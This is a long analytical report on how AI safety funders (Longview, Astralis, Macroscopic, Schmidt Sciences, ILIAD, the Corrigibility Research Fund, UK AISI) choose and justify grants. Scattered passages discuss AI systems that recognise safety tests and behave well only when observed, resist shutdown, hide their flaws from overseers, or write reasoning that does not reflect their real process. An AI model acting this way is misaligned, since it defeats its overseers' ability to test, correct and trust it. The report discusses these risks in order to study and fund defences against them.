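In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview Philanthropy (2025) named American policy advocacy as an underfunded priority that its AI team had supported. It also said the team had helped start two fields, digital sentience and hardware-enabled mechanisms.

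Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of AI chips that record or limit how people use them. A chip could confirm roughly where it is, which would help expose smuggling, or keep a secure record of how much computing a training run used. If two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its companies' code. A chip that reports the size of a run and nothing else could satisfy both. Engineers would first have to make such a chip hard to tamper with, even for a government that owns it, and manufacturers would have to build it. Tallinn also lists hardware-level controls among the constructive projects in his priorities.

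The term "policy advocacy" is less clear. It could include former officials who help congressional staff draft a bill, or campaigners who attack the labs. Longview itself does little lobbying, though its grantees may do much more. Its American charity spent $23,086 on direct contact with legislators in 2024, less than 1 percent of its expenses, according to Siviq, a site that republishes American charities' tax filings.

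### Funding research on digital minds

Digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences such as pleasure or pain, was on Todd's list of areas that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* invited applications jointly with Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The three funders argued that researchers in universities and AI companies now take the possibility seriously, while AI is spreading quickly. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered money for new organisations and for programmes at existing ones, and in some cases free administrative help.

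The call attracted more good proposals than the funders could pay for. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* advertised about $2.5m of projects it had vetted that still lacked funding. This supports the view that the area was neglected, although Longview was using the figure to attract donors.

Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, has given a rough combined breakdown of the fund's spending and the donations on which Longview advised. About 50 percent goes to field-building, 40 percent to research, a little over 10 percent to work aimed at AI companies, and another 10 percent to communications, preparatory policy work and other projects. These approximate shares add up to more than 100 percent.

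He gave these figures in reply to Zach Stein-Perlman, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not this one. Stein-Perlman cares mainly about what kinds of minds will fill the far future. He feared that broad field-building would recruit people to study whether today's systems are conscious, and doubted that Longview could redirect them later. Freitas-Groff shares the long-term aim but thinks a funder can't recruit that precisely, because hardly anyone specializes in the long-term questions yet. A funder can choose between, say, machine-learning researchers and lawyers, and suggest topics to them. He also thinks policy on digital minds will need a mature science of them.

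By his estimates, about a tenth of the field-building and a quarter of the research concern the place of AI minds in society, including trade with them. Together that is about 15 percent of the total, a share he wanted to grow. The two men partly agreed about which work is best, but disagreed about whether the other 85 percent helps make that work happen. Derek Shiller, another participant, supported the broader approach. He expected politics to decide which minds people create in large numbers, and thought a community with a reputation for good research would have more influence on that decision.

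The answer depends on how soon society makes such decisions. If they are twenty years away, a new academic field could train the people who will advise legislators. If companies settle the main questions in the next three years, working with them looks better, though that work receives only about a tenth of the money.

### The public fund that Longview is closing

The Emerging Challenges Fund was the one part of Longview's grantmaking open to anyone. In 2025 it received $1.5m from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. Projects had to meet Longview's usual standards and pass two further tests:

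- The project needs a clear public case for its impact that appeals to a wide range of donors.
- The project should benefit from having many donors, for example because it needs to show that it is independent of large funders and the AI industry.

Grantees always had to pass the first test and usually passed the second. Longview made six grants in 2025, which would average $250,000 if the grants used all of that year's donations. The policy grants went to groups working on frontier AI rules in the United States and Europe. Their aims included bringing more qualified people into government and supporting discussions between Americans and Chinese about AI and arms control. The research grants supported tests of what AI systems can do, studies of whether they make biological attacks easier, and work on the wider effects of rapid progress.

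An early grant shows what Longview meant by a clear case. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, reported that the fund gave $220,000 to an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. That project later became METR, which tests frontier models independently. A donor with no technical training can understand why someone other than the developer should test a dangerous product.

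The second test mattered most in 2024. Over half the fund's money that year went to civil society groups invited to help draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*. Longview thought these groups needed funding quickly, and from varied sources so that they would remain credible. A specialist who joins the drafting can propose exact wording, which a petition can't do. But hundreds of organisations took part, so it is hard to attribute a clause in the final text to any one grant.

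Longview's American tax filing for 2024 lists some recipients of this kind of grant. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received $219,000 for expert research and collaboration on AI governance in Europe. The Players Philanthropy Fund received $51,000 for the same purpose and the AI Objectives Institute $18,843. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in the American government, received $116,285 in general support. Pacific Forum received $50,000 for a dialogue between the United States and China.

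These five grants total $455,128. Another $892,714, almost two-thirds of the charity's grants, went to European recipients whose names are not in the published filing. One of the named recipients, the Players Philanthropy Fund, holds money for projects that have no charity of their own, so a different group may have done the work.

Longview has stopped accepting donations to its public fund. Its closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview's comparative advantage is advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5m since August 2022, and its $1.5m in donations for 2025 was about 2 percent of what Longview directed that year. The decision makes sense as a use of staff time, but it removes the part of Longview's work that outsiders could follow most easily. Longview has promised a final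 report on the fund later in 2026.

The public fund was also a poor guide to Longview's beliefs because the two tests excluded projects that only a specialist would understand. Longview says that keeping some funds' reports confidential lets those funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Its published grants therefore probably make it look more conventional than it is.

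### Astralis: European money for Europe and Asia

Astralis consists of a British nonprofit and a Swedish foundation. It believes that European and Chinese rules will strongly influence how AI develops worldwide, and that both regions have too little philanthropic money and expertise for their importance. It made this case in *AI Governance Fund Lead*, a job advertisement for the head of its Shared Horizons fund. By then the fund had raised $5.8m from five donors and made grants to 11 organisations.

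The second part of the argument is that European money "commands a premium" there. A dollar from Europe can apparently achieve more than one from America, even for the same grantee. One likely reason is that European officials may distrust a think tank that depends on American technology fortunes. Another is that Chinese researchers may face suspicion at home if an American foundation pays for their meetings. Astralis has many donors, none of them dominant according to Manifund. It also refuses money from major AI companies, governments and political parties active in AI policy. Both facts should help its grantees appear independent. An American funder could agree with Astralis about everything and still leave policy work in Brussels to it, because the argument doesn't claim that European policy is the best cause in general.

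Astralis's case for China starts from the race that worries Tallinn and FLI. A law that binds every American company does not bind a Chinese one, and American politicians often cite this as a reason not to pass it. For a grant to reduce the danger through cooperation, something like the following has to happen:

1. Scientists and former officials from both countries meet regularly and come to trust each other.
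2. They agree on which AI capabilities would threaten both countries.
3. They advise their own governments, which take the advice seriously.
4. The governments agree on limits and on ways to check compliance.
5. Companies in both countries keep to the limits.

Philanthropists can fund the first two steps at modest cost. The third is harder, especially in China, where outsiders can rarely tell who listens to whom. The fourth could depend on the kind of chip Longview wants engineers to develop. A dialogue can still be useful if the later steps fail, because officials would know whom to call in a crisis. But governments can also substitute friendly talks for binding limits.

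Manifund names three Astralis grantees:

- The Institute for Law & AI studies how existing and future law applies to AI. Astralis supports its EU team. The AI Act gives the developers of the most capable models new duties, and officials and courts still have to decide what many of them mean in practice.
- The Singapore AI Safety Hub brings together people who work on AI safety in Singapore. The city has close ties with both China and the United States, so researchers from either country can meet there more easily than in the other's capital.
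- The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, advises diplomats and United Nations bodies. Its work matters most if countries outside the leading group get a say in international rules.

Two of these organisations mainly do policy work and the third mainly does field-building. All three fit Astralis's stated beliefs well, but they are a small part of its portfolio. By August 2026, Astralis had paid more than $30m to over 15 organisations in its first 18 months. Its grants range from $50,000 to more than $2m, so the three could have received anywhere from $150,000 to more than $6m in total.

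Astralis said in August 2026 that it had mobilised more than $60m that year and wanted to make $100m of grants in 2027. "Mobilised" may include pledges, or gifts that donors make elsewhere on its advice. If Astralis is right that both experts and money are scarce in Europe and Asia, it may struggle to spend that much well in 2027. Each large grant would also make those regions less neglected. A more recent Astralis Foundation job posting covers a wider range of work, including field-building, countries between the superpowers, and public understanding.

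### Macroscopic: avoiding the worst futures

Four people founded Macroscopic in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic. Two of the founders, Jonas Vollmer and David Althaus, came from a circle of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) whose priority was preventing suffering on a vast scale.

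Most AI safety funders talk mainly about extinction or loss of control. People whose main concern is suffering think some futures would be worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship that tortures its enemies or an economy built on billions of suffering digital minds. For them, a small chance of such a future can matter more than a larger chance of extinction.

In an example with invented numbers, a good future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. One grant moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future, and another moves 0.2 percentage points from a terrible future to a good one.

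| Grant | Gain if the terrible future is worth −1 | Gain if it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of extinction by 1 point | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cuts the chance of a terrible future by 0.2 points | 0.004 | 0.022 |

Both funders agree on all the probabilities, but the first grant is better if a terrible future is worth −1, and the second is better if it is worth −10. The first grant can also do harm if it pays for research that makes AI obey its users, whoever they are, and 5 percent of the futures it saves from extinction turn out terrible. In that case, its gain falls to 0.0045 if a terrible future is worth −10, and it does slightly more harm than good at −20.

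*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse AI that does what they want, because they might still endorse their values after long reflection. Technical research on making AI obedient would not remove that danger. The essay presents information security and control over computing power as more promising, since both can keep the most powerful systems away from fanatics. It also recommends protecting liberal democracy and reducing polarisation.

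Macroscopic's priorities follow a similar pattern. EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, lists them as conflict between advanced AI systems, misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI itself. Macroscopic also funds work on animal welfare. A funder worried only about extinction could support the first two priorities, since a war or an AI-made weapon could kill everyone. The welfare grants point more clearly to a concern with suffering, as does a past grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that specialises in studying the worst possible futures.

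Macroscopic's largest known grant is for work on cooperative AI. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* reports that in 2021 the funder committed $15m to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3m to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI. The theory is that even obedient AI systems can harm everyone when they deal with one another. For example, two systems negotiating for rival states might each commit to a threat to make the other give way. If both commit at the same time, neither can back down, and both carry out their threats even though each obeyed its owner.

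Research on this problem can do harm as well as good. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor, about $70,000, to define and measure the capabilities that let AI systems coerce others. Some of these capabilities are also essential for cooperation. A system that can make believable promises is a better partner, but it can also make believable threats. A funder focused on conflict would want to know whether the research helps cooperation or coercion more, which it couldn't learn by only counting papers or trained researchers.

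In 2026 the foundation joined a larger call for research on groups of AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems rather than a single one. That possibility gives people who don't share Macroscopic's particular concern with suffering a reason to fund the same work.

Macroscopic has also supported the Institute for Law & AI and New York University's programme on mind, ethics and policy, which studies the moral status of animals and AI. The two amounts from 2021 are weak evidence of its present spending. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15m. Macroscopic says its ceiling of $100m a year covers investments as well as grants, which may leave even less for AI safety grants. It has invested in frontier labs, including Anthropic.

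### Expert influence or public pressure

The table brings together the named grants with the clearest connection to each funder's beliefs.

| Funder | Recipient | Main activity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | Rethink Priorities, for AI governance in Europe | Policy work | $219,000 |
| Longview | Evaluations project that became METR | Technical research | $220,000 |
| Longview | Pacific Forum, for a US–China dialogue | Policy work | $50,000 |
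| Astralis | Institute for Law & AI, EU team | Policy work | Not published |
| Astralis | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Field-building | Not published |
| Astralis | Simon Institute | Policy work | Not published |
| Macroscopic | Cooperative AI Foundation | Technical research | $15m |
| Macroscopic | Carnegie Mellon University | Technical research | $3m |
| Macroscopic | New York University programme | Research on AI and animal minds | Not published |

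None of these recipients focuses on public campaigning, whereas about a third of the money on FLI's 2025 list went to work that is mainly advocacy. The difference suits these funders' goals. Officials can't use opinion polls to settle the details of a testing rule, and Chinese scientists are unlikely to attend a meeting organised by people who run advertisements against their government. An early public campaign about AI minds could turn an open scientific question into a political dispute.

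The named grants are not a representative sample, though. The Frontier AI Fund pays for communications and advocacy, and Astralis wants grantmakers who know about strategic communications. Recipients of communications and advocacy grants may prefer not to have their funders named publicly. Longview in particular may support a good deal of public pressure that does not appear among its named grants.

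If Macroscopic accepts the argument about fanaticism, it has the strongest reason to be careful about confrontation. A campaign that taught people to see opponents as enemies could slow AI down and still make the worst futures more likely. SFC has a similar concern about grants that inflame public discussion. This caution doesn't have to rule out firm campaigns for legal limits on AI, because laws that keep powerful systems away from fanatics also need votes to pass.

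Expert influence works best when officials already want to act and need to know how. FLI thinks officials aren't motivated enough to act, which would leave good advice unused. If FLI is right, its advertisements help Longview's policy specialists, even if those specialists would never endorse them. The specialists' work also helps FLI, because frightened legislators without good advice could pass a law that does nothing about the most dangerous systems.

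### Whether funders should choose grantees in private

Private selection can mean that a funder doesn't invite applications, that it doesn't publish its grants, or both. The case for not inviting applications is fairly strong. SFF's recommenders had less than half a minute for their first look at each application, whereas a funder that approaches a few promising groups can investigate each for weeks. Such a funder can also ask someone to start a project that nobody has proposed. And it can act when an opportunity is about to disappear, as Longview did for the groups helping to write the European code. Longview says it can do this within days.

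A funder can move quickly and research its grants carefully without keeping them secret afterwards. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research and still publishes a long list of grants, although the list omits some of its largest. Secrecy needs a different justification, such as danger to the people involved. A Chinese academic could suffer if officials misunderstood a foreign grant, and a conservative think tank could lose influence if its allies discovered that it shared funders with its opponents. Donors may also want privacy, and an adviser who exposed them would soon lose clients.

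These reasons apply to some grants, but other funders disclose grants for work that sounds just as sensitive. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists $250,000 to Pacific Forum for talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 over two years for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. These examples show that a sensitive subject alone doesn't justify keeping a whole portfolio private. They don't prove that every such grant could be public, because funders may publish only the dialogues whose participants agreed to it.

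Secrecy also makes it harder for other donors to avoid funging. If they don't know that Longview's private fund already supports a group, they may give that group money it doesn't need and pass over a group that nobody has found. Giving What We Can says that major funders often give less to an organisation after the Emerging Challenges Fund has supported it. They can do this only when they know about the grant.

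Mistakes are also harder to find. Longview makes numerical predictions about its grants and checks them later, which is more than many funders do. If it published the results, even without naming grantees, outsiders could see whether about 70 percent of the grants it considered 70 percent likely to succeed actually succeeded. Donors see the reports, but many of them hired Longview because they could not judge such grants themselves. Macroscopic had assets of about $200m in 2022 and doesn't seek donations, so it has even less need to persuade outsiders.

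An independent evaluation can answer part of this objection. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund on behalf of Giving What We Can, and saw internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. He found that Longview had solid processes, which generally worked as intended in the grants he examined. He recommended the fund, and Giving What We Can planned to put half the budget of its own catastrophic risk fund into it.

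That is useful evidence about Longview's methods in 2023, but it calls for some caution. Giving What We Can had helped create the fund and written its grant reports until that same month. The review also came a year before the Frontier AI Fund started, and it covered the fund with the clearest and most cautious grants. A similar review of the private funds, by someone who didn't help set them up, would give outsiders much more information without exposing any grantee.

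The discussion of digital sentience shows that even limited disclosure is useful. Freitas-Groff named no grantees, but his rough percentages allowed a critic to say which half of the spending seemed doubtful and why. Longview could publish the same kind of breakdown for the Frontier AI Fund, and Astralis could publish one by country and activity, without revealing who attended a dialogue.

Private selection also disadvantages people the funder has never met. When Longview and Macroscopic wanted to build up the field of digital sentience, which had few established groups, they used an open call and received more good projects than they could fund. AI safety in much of Asia is at a similar stage. Astralis accepts emails about funding but no unsolicited requests, so it depends on its staff and their contacts to find the best people in places it says others have overlooked.

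## Schmidt Sciences and ILIAD: two views of useful technical research

Schmidt Sciences and ILIAD both put technical research first, which many other funders don't, but they disagree about which research is useful. Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, wants universities to build a science of testing and controlling AI, starting with today's systems. ILIAD is a small nonprofit for mathematical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It looks for basic concepts that would still hold for far more capable systems. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a separate and much smaller programme, has a similar outlook to ILIAD's and explains it more fully.

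### Schmidt's case for academic science

Researchers have recorded many cases of AI systems behaving unsafely, but findings and fixes for one model often don't carry over to another. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* adds that many safety tests are brittle, overlap heavily, or are easy to train a model to pass. Schmidt wants tests with construct validity, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure, and predictive validity, meaning their scores predict what the model will do in real use.

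Schmidt looks to universities for this because the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have little commercial reason to pay for basic research that benefits everyone. Academics have more reason to do it but lack computing power and access to models. If a grant supplies both, they can find out which tests predict real failures, and companies and governments can use those tests when deciding whether to release a model. As with Cybench, the weakness is that a bad score may not change the decision.

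The first programme, described in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), supported 27 projects with an average of about $370,000 each. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Both can want valid tests even if they disagree about superintelligence.

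Twelve of the 27 titles mention agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. One is "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Engineers use "five nines" to mean success 99.999 percent of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37 percent of the time, whereas at five nines it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Establishing such reliability by testing alone is slow, because researchers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 100,000.

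Another project studies whether a cautious AI model can act as a guardrail for a more capable one, as a step towards what Bengio calls "Scientist AI". UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later helped to fund work on Scientist AI at Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. In AISI's description of the method, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce its incentive to deceive. Whether such a checker can oversee a more knowledgeable system is still an open problem.

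Schmidt's project list gives titles but no results or amounts, so it doesn't show what the first $10m has achieved. The list also includes 20 later projects on inference-time compute, the computing a model does while working out an answer. Several study whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its conclusion, which matters because an overseer who reads that reasoning can catch a dangerous plan only if the model writes it down.

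In 2026 Schmidt issued three calls for proposals:

- The call on trustworthy AI closed on 17 May. Griffin (2026), in *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*, reported grants of up to $1m for focused projects and $1m to $5m or more for large teams.
- The call on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, closed on 26 May.
- The call on multi-agent safety, run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, closed on 9 August. It offered grants of up to $1m over one or two years.

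Schmidt expected to decide on the first two calls in the summer, but by 1 November it had announced no recipients for any of the three, according to Manifund. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt had not named a successor. His departure may have contributed to the delay.

### ILIAD's search for better concepts

ILIAD began in 2024 as a conference. Its organisers' goal, stated in *Announcing ILIAD Theoretical AI Alignment Conference*, was "finding the True Names of AI alignment". A True Name is a mathematical definition so exact that a powerful system can pursue it without exploiting a gap between the definition and what people meant. Customer ratings, for example, are not a True Name for good service, because a system that tries hard enough to raise them may flatter customers or fake reviews.

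ILIAD now runs conferences, courses and fellowships, and hopes to start research groups like Timaeus and Simplex, which apply mathematics to neural networks. It also invites funding proposals from organisations and individuals, including people outside conventional academic careers. Manifund notes that ILIAD doesn't publish grant sizes, so outsiders can't compare its beliefs with its spending as they can for SFF.

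ILIAD is open to outsiders, but expects them to have mathematical training. It selects students for its four-week course mainly for mathematical skill, which usually comes from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The April 2026 class had 16 students, from 40 applicants. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* explains that the course covers deep learning and interpretability as well as abstract theories of agency. ILIAD's theorists hope to explain present systems with concepts that will still be useful after those systems are replaced.

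### The Corrigibility Research Fund

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, manages the Corrigibility Research Fund as an unpaid volunteer. The donor Peter McCluskey provided most of the initial support, and Lightcone Infrastructure houses the fund. A corrigible AI aims to keep its human overseers in charge, so it points out its own flaws and lets the overseers correct it or shut it down. Harms distinguishes this from an AI that merely follows orders, or that submits because its overseers have left it no choice.

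In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms (2026) argues that nearly all AI safety money goes to evaluations, interpretability and control (methods that stop an untrusted system from doing harm). He thinks these leave the core problem unsolved. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and developers can't reliably tell whether it has learned the goal they intended or another that earned the same rewards. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can achieve little once it is off. Philosophers also disagree about which values would be safe to give it.

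Corrigibility could make these mistakes easier to survive. Harms hopes that even an imperfectly corrigible AI would help its overseers find and fix its flaws, so that developers could improve it step by step. His argument depends heavily on that hope, because if a slightly flawed system hides its flaws instead, developers are no better off. Harms acknowledges that corrigibility also does nothing to stop a dictator who controls the AI.

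When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested Harms's theory in practice. The fund's first round, in August 2026, began to change that. It received more than 100 applications requesting about $2.5m in total, and Harms chose eight, worth $132,000. That is small even compared with the $1.67m that SFF recommended for related theory in 2025.

| Recipient | Project | Grant |
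|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | A corrigibility test, and training a model to pass it | $35,000 |
| Jared Glover | How models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
| Florian Dietz | A separate channel for a model to report its own misbehaviour | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | A mathematical definition, with computer-checked proofs | $20,000 |
| Principled Agents | Rubi Hudson's new research group on corrigibility | $20,000 |
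| Alfaxad Eyembe | Games that illustrate corrigibility | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | Training a corrigible model | $3,000 |
| Nick R. | AI systems that override people for their own good | $1,500 |

Harms's *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* describes the three parts of Kahn's test: multiple-choice questions checked by experts, the model's reports about itself, and simulated tasks in which it has to act. A second AI model scores the tasks against human-written rubrics. Kahn will then train freely downloadable models to have corrigibility as their only goal, and see whether traits such as obedience and openness emerge together, as Harms's theory predicts. If they don't, that would count against his idea that corrigibility is a single disposition, but a positive result might not hold for much more capable models.

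Kahn, Glover, Dietz, Saudek and Nick R., who mainly propose experiments on present models, received 60 percent of the money. The only grant for a mathematical definition accounts for 15 percent. Although the fund doubts present methods, Harms also wants to influence the AI systems that companies build, so he rejects most theory that is incompatible with machine learning or too obscure to interest people working on real systems. He also had few theoretical proposals to choose from. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he writes that almost nobody proposed philosophical or mathematical work, although he would have welcomed it.

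Schmidt and Harms differ more clearly in whom they fund. Schmidt mostly backs established academics. Harms prefers outsiders who were interested in corrigibility before there was money for it. He places far more value on someone moving permanently into alignment, when they would otherwise have worked on AI capabilities, than on any single project. He also pays prizes for finished work ($75,000 so far), which suit theory well because it is hard to predict which ideas will lead anywhere.

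### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project covers much of the range of research between Schmidt's and ILIAD's priorities. It launched in July 2025 with over £15m and later grew to £27m. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants refine their plans, and chose 60.

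| Programme | Money | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's first programme | $10m | 27 | about $370,000 |
| Alignment Project | £27m | 60 | £450,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | $132,000 | 8 | $16,500 |

The philanthropic partners include Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the total. These sources of money raise the same questions about independence whether the research is theoretical or empirical.

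UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two main aims of the project's agenda. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and the other is to build systems that don't try. The first resembles the control research that Harms considers well funded, and the second is closer to his own interest. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

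Some of the grants are quite theoretical. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI, including how a system's behaviour might change if its designers chose what it remembers and forgets. This is the kind of conceptual work that ILIAD wants, so a funder can favour theory without favouring people outside universities.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a reason Harms could accept for supporting such work. OpenAI wants research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI becomes more capable. A funder can therefore expect present methods to keep working and still pay for theory as insurance. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so other funders would have to support the next round of this research.

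### Whether academic research can keep up

One objection to Schmidt's approach is that universities are slow. Open Philanthropy (2025) expected the most capable AI system in history to appear that year, and thought it might be surpassed several times, a few weeks or months apart. A researcher who applied to Schmidt in May 2026 was still waiting in November, and might then need a year or two to finish the work. By that time, the model in the proposal could be obsolete.

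Schmidt responds by looking for methods that will stay useful after the systems they study are replaced. For instance, a good way to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training would be useful for any later model. This response is convincing for general methods, but less so for a benchmark of one product's weaknesses. Speed is also a problem for ILIAD. *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* (2026) gives short timelines as the reason for bringing people into the field faster. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, there may be too little time to discover the right concepts, prove that they work and persuade companies to use them. Short timelines favour research that can produce something useful quickly, which will often be work on present systems.

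The more serious objection is that experiments on present systems miss the hardest problem. A very capable system might recognise a safety test and behave well only because researchers are watching. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and safe models always pass the test. If 90 percent of the dangerous models fail, only about 1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. But if 95 percent of the dangerous models pass because they recognise the test, almost 10 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, and developers learn very little from the result.

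Schmidt is aware of the problem. One of its later projects, "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models", takes its name from the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Schmidt's agenda also includes overseeing systems more capable than people. Harms could reply that a model too weak to hide its intentions can't show researchers how a stronger one would hide them. That is partly right, but early, clumsy deception can still reveal how deception arises and which signs of it are hard to conceal.

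### Whether theory can do without experiments

Critics of foundational research worry that it gets too little correction from experiments. A proof holds only if its assumptions do, and researchers can spend years on a model of an ideal agent without learning that real networks don't resemble it. The seminal work on corrigibility, for example, is more than a decade old, yet Harms writes that, to a first approximation, nobody understands corrigibility, himself included.

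Part of the reply is that waiting for experiments may be impossible. Nobody can safely test an uncontrolled superintelligence, so developers need some reason to trust their methods before they build one. Theory can also show that a plan fails in principle, which would save researchers from testing many versions of it. Harms thinks formal mathematics has a limited role in building AI with today's methods but is extremely valuable for finding mistakes in people's intuitions.

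Many theorists also accept that they need data. *PIRAMID Progress and Plans* describes proving results about idealised models, working out what statistical patterns those results imply, and checking for the patterns in realistic networks. *Call for Collaboration Renormalization for AI Safety*, which invites researchers to apply methods from physics to neural networks, also says the theories must stay relevant to real systems. The Alignment Research Center, the theory group that METR grew out of, has turned one of its research questions into a public contest (ARC), which means it doesn't have to rely only on its own judgement of its progress.

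These efforts answer the complaint that theorists never look at experiments, but so far they are mostly plans and early work. A theory that correctly predicted how a new model would fail, before anyone observed the failure, would be much stronger evidence for this approach. Kahn's experiment could be a small test of this kind.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether more capable systems will fail in the same ways as present ones. If failures change gradually, researchers can study each generation of models and improve their methods in time for the next. If a system quickly becomes able to hide its aims and resist correction, methods that worked on its predecessors could all fail at the same time. In that case, even uncertain theory might be worth more than another good test. A large funder can hedge by supporting both, as Open Philanthropy did when its 2025 call covered safety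 methods for near-human systems and for superintelligence. Harms can't hedge much with $132,000, so he has good reason to concentrate on what he thinks other funders neglect.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Research on present systems can also make them more capable. If the "Five Nines" project succeeds, agents will make fewer dangerous mistakes, but companies will also be able to sell them for longer and more important tasks. The Alignment Project funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to develop a training method whose outcomes are easier to predict. As part of the work, they will test whether a change to the standard design of AI models speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, a frontier lab could adopt that change even if the training method did nothing for safety.

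Harms tries to refuse grants that would noticeably speed up AI, and he is wary of research that a lab would eagerly hire someone to do. He mentions the opposing view that a strict rule against advancing capabilities would leave almost no good alignment work to fund. He warns that his own grants also carry risk, because a promising recipient could go on to work at Anthropic, or a lab could use a corrigibility test to make its models look safer than they are.

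Schmidt has less reason to avoid the overlap because it wants AI to advance. In November 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18m for 28 researchers under AI2050, a separate fellowship programme whose projects include building "AI scientists" as well as safer models. A funder who thinks the race between labs is the main danger would probably object to AI scientists, since they could speed up AI research.

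The harm from a safety grant depends on whether labs would soon have made the same discovery anyway. If they would, refusing the grant barely slows them down and loses the safety benefit. Basic insights are harder to judge, because a better theory of how networks learn could help labs train stronger models in ways nobody foresees. Keeping such results private would reduce that risk, but it would also make them less valuable as public goods, and producing public goods is one of Schmidt's main reasons for funding academics.

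## BlueDot, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and AISTOF: backing people and new projects early

The Corrigibility Research Fund's first grants averaged $16,500, which is too small for most large foundations. Several other funders also mainly make small or early grants. They believe a modest sum at the right time can help start a career or project that a large funder would support only years later, if at all. They disagree about who should choose the recipients and whether AI safety has a greater shortage of people or organisations.

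EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), argues that reliable early money should lead more people to try starting organisations, because they otherwise have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. It says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Like Coefficient Giving, it wants organisations to be ready before far more money arrives, and it cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37bn to $100bn a year to philanthropy.

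Large funders have a practical reason to neglect grants of this size. If evaluating any grant costs $4,000 in staff time, that adds 0.2 percent to the cost of a $2m grant and 16 percent to the cost of a $25,000 one. Funders of small projects need a cheaper way to judge them, and five funders have found different ones.

| Funder | Typical grant | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
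| BlueDot Impact | Up to $20,000, or $20,000–$200,000 for a career change | Staff | Totals and a partial list |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | A team of four | Some grantees' names |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Formerly part-time managers, now full-time staff | A public database |
| Manifund's regranting programme | About $14,000 on average in its 2025 cycle | Individual regrantors | Every grant, usually with reasons |
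| AISTOF | About $100,000 for the grants that are public | In effect, one person | Mainly the grants it makes through Manifund |

### BlueDot and GTR: betting on people

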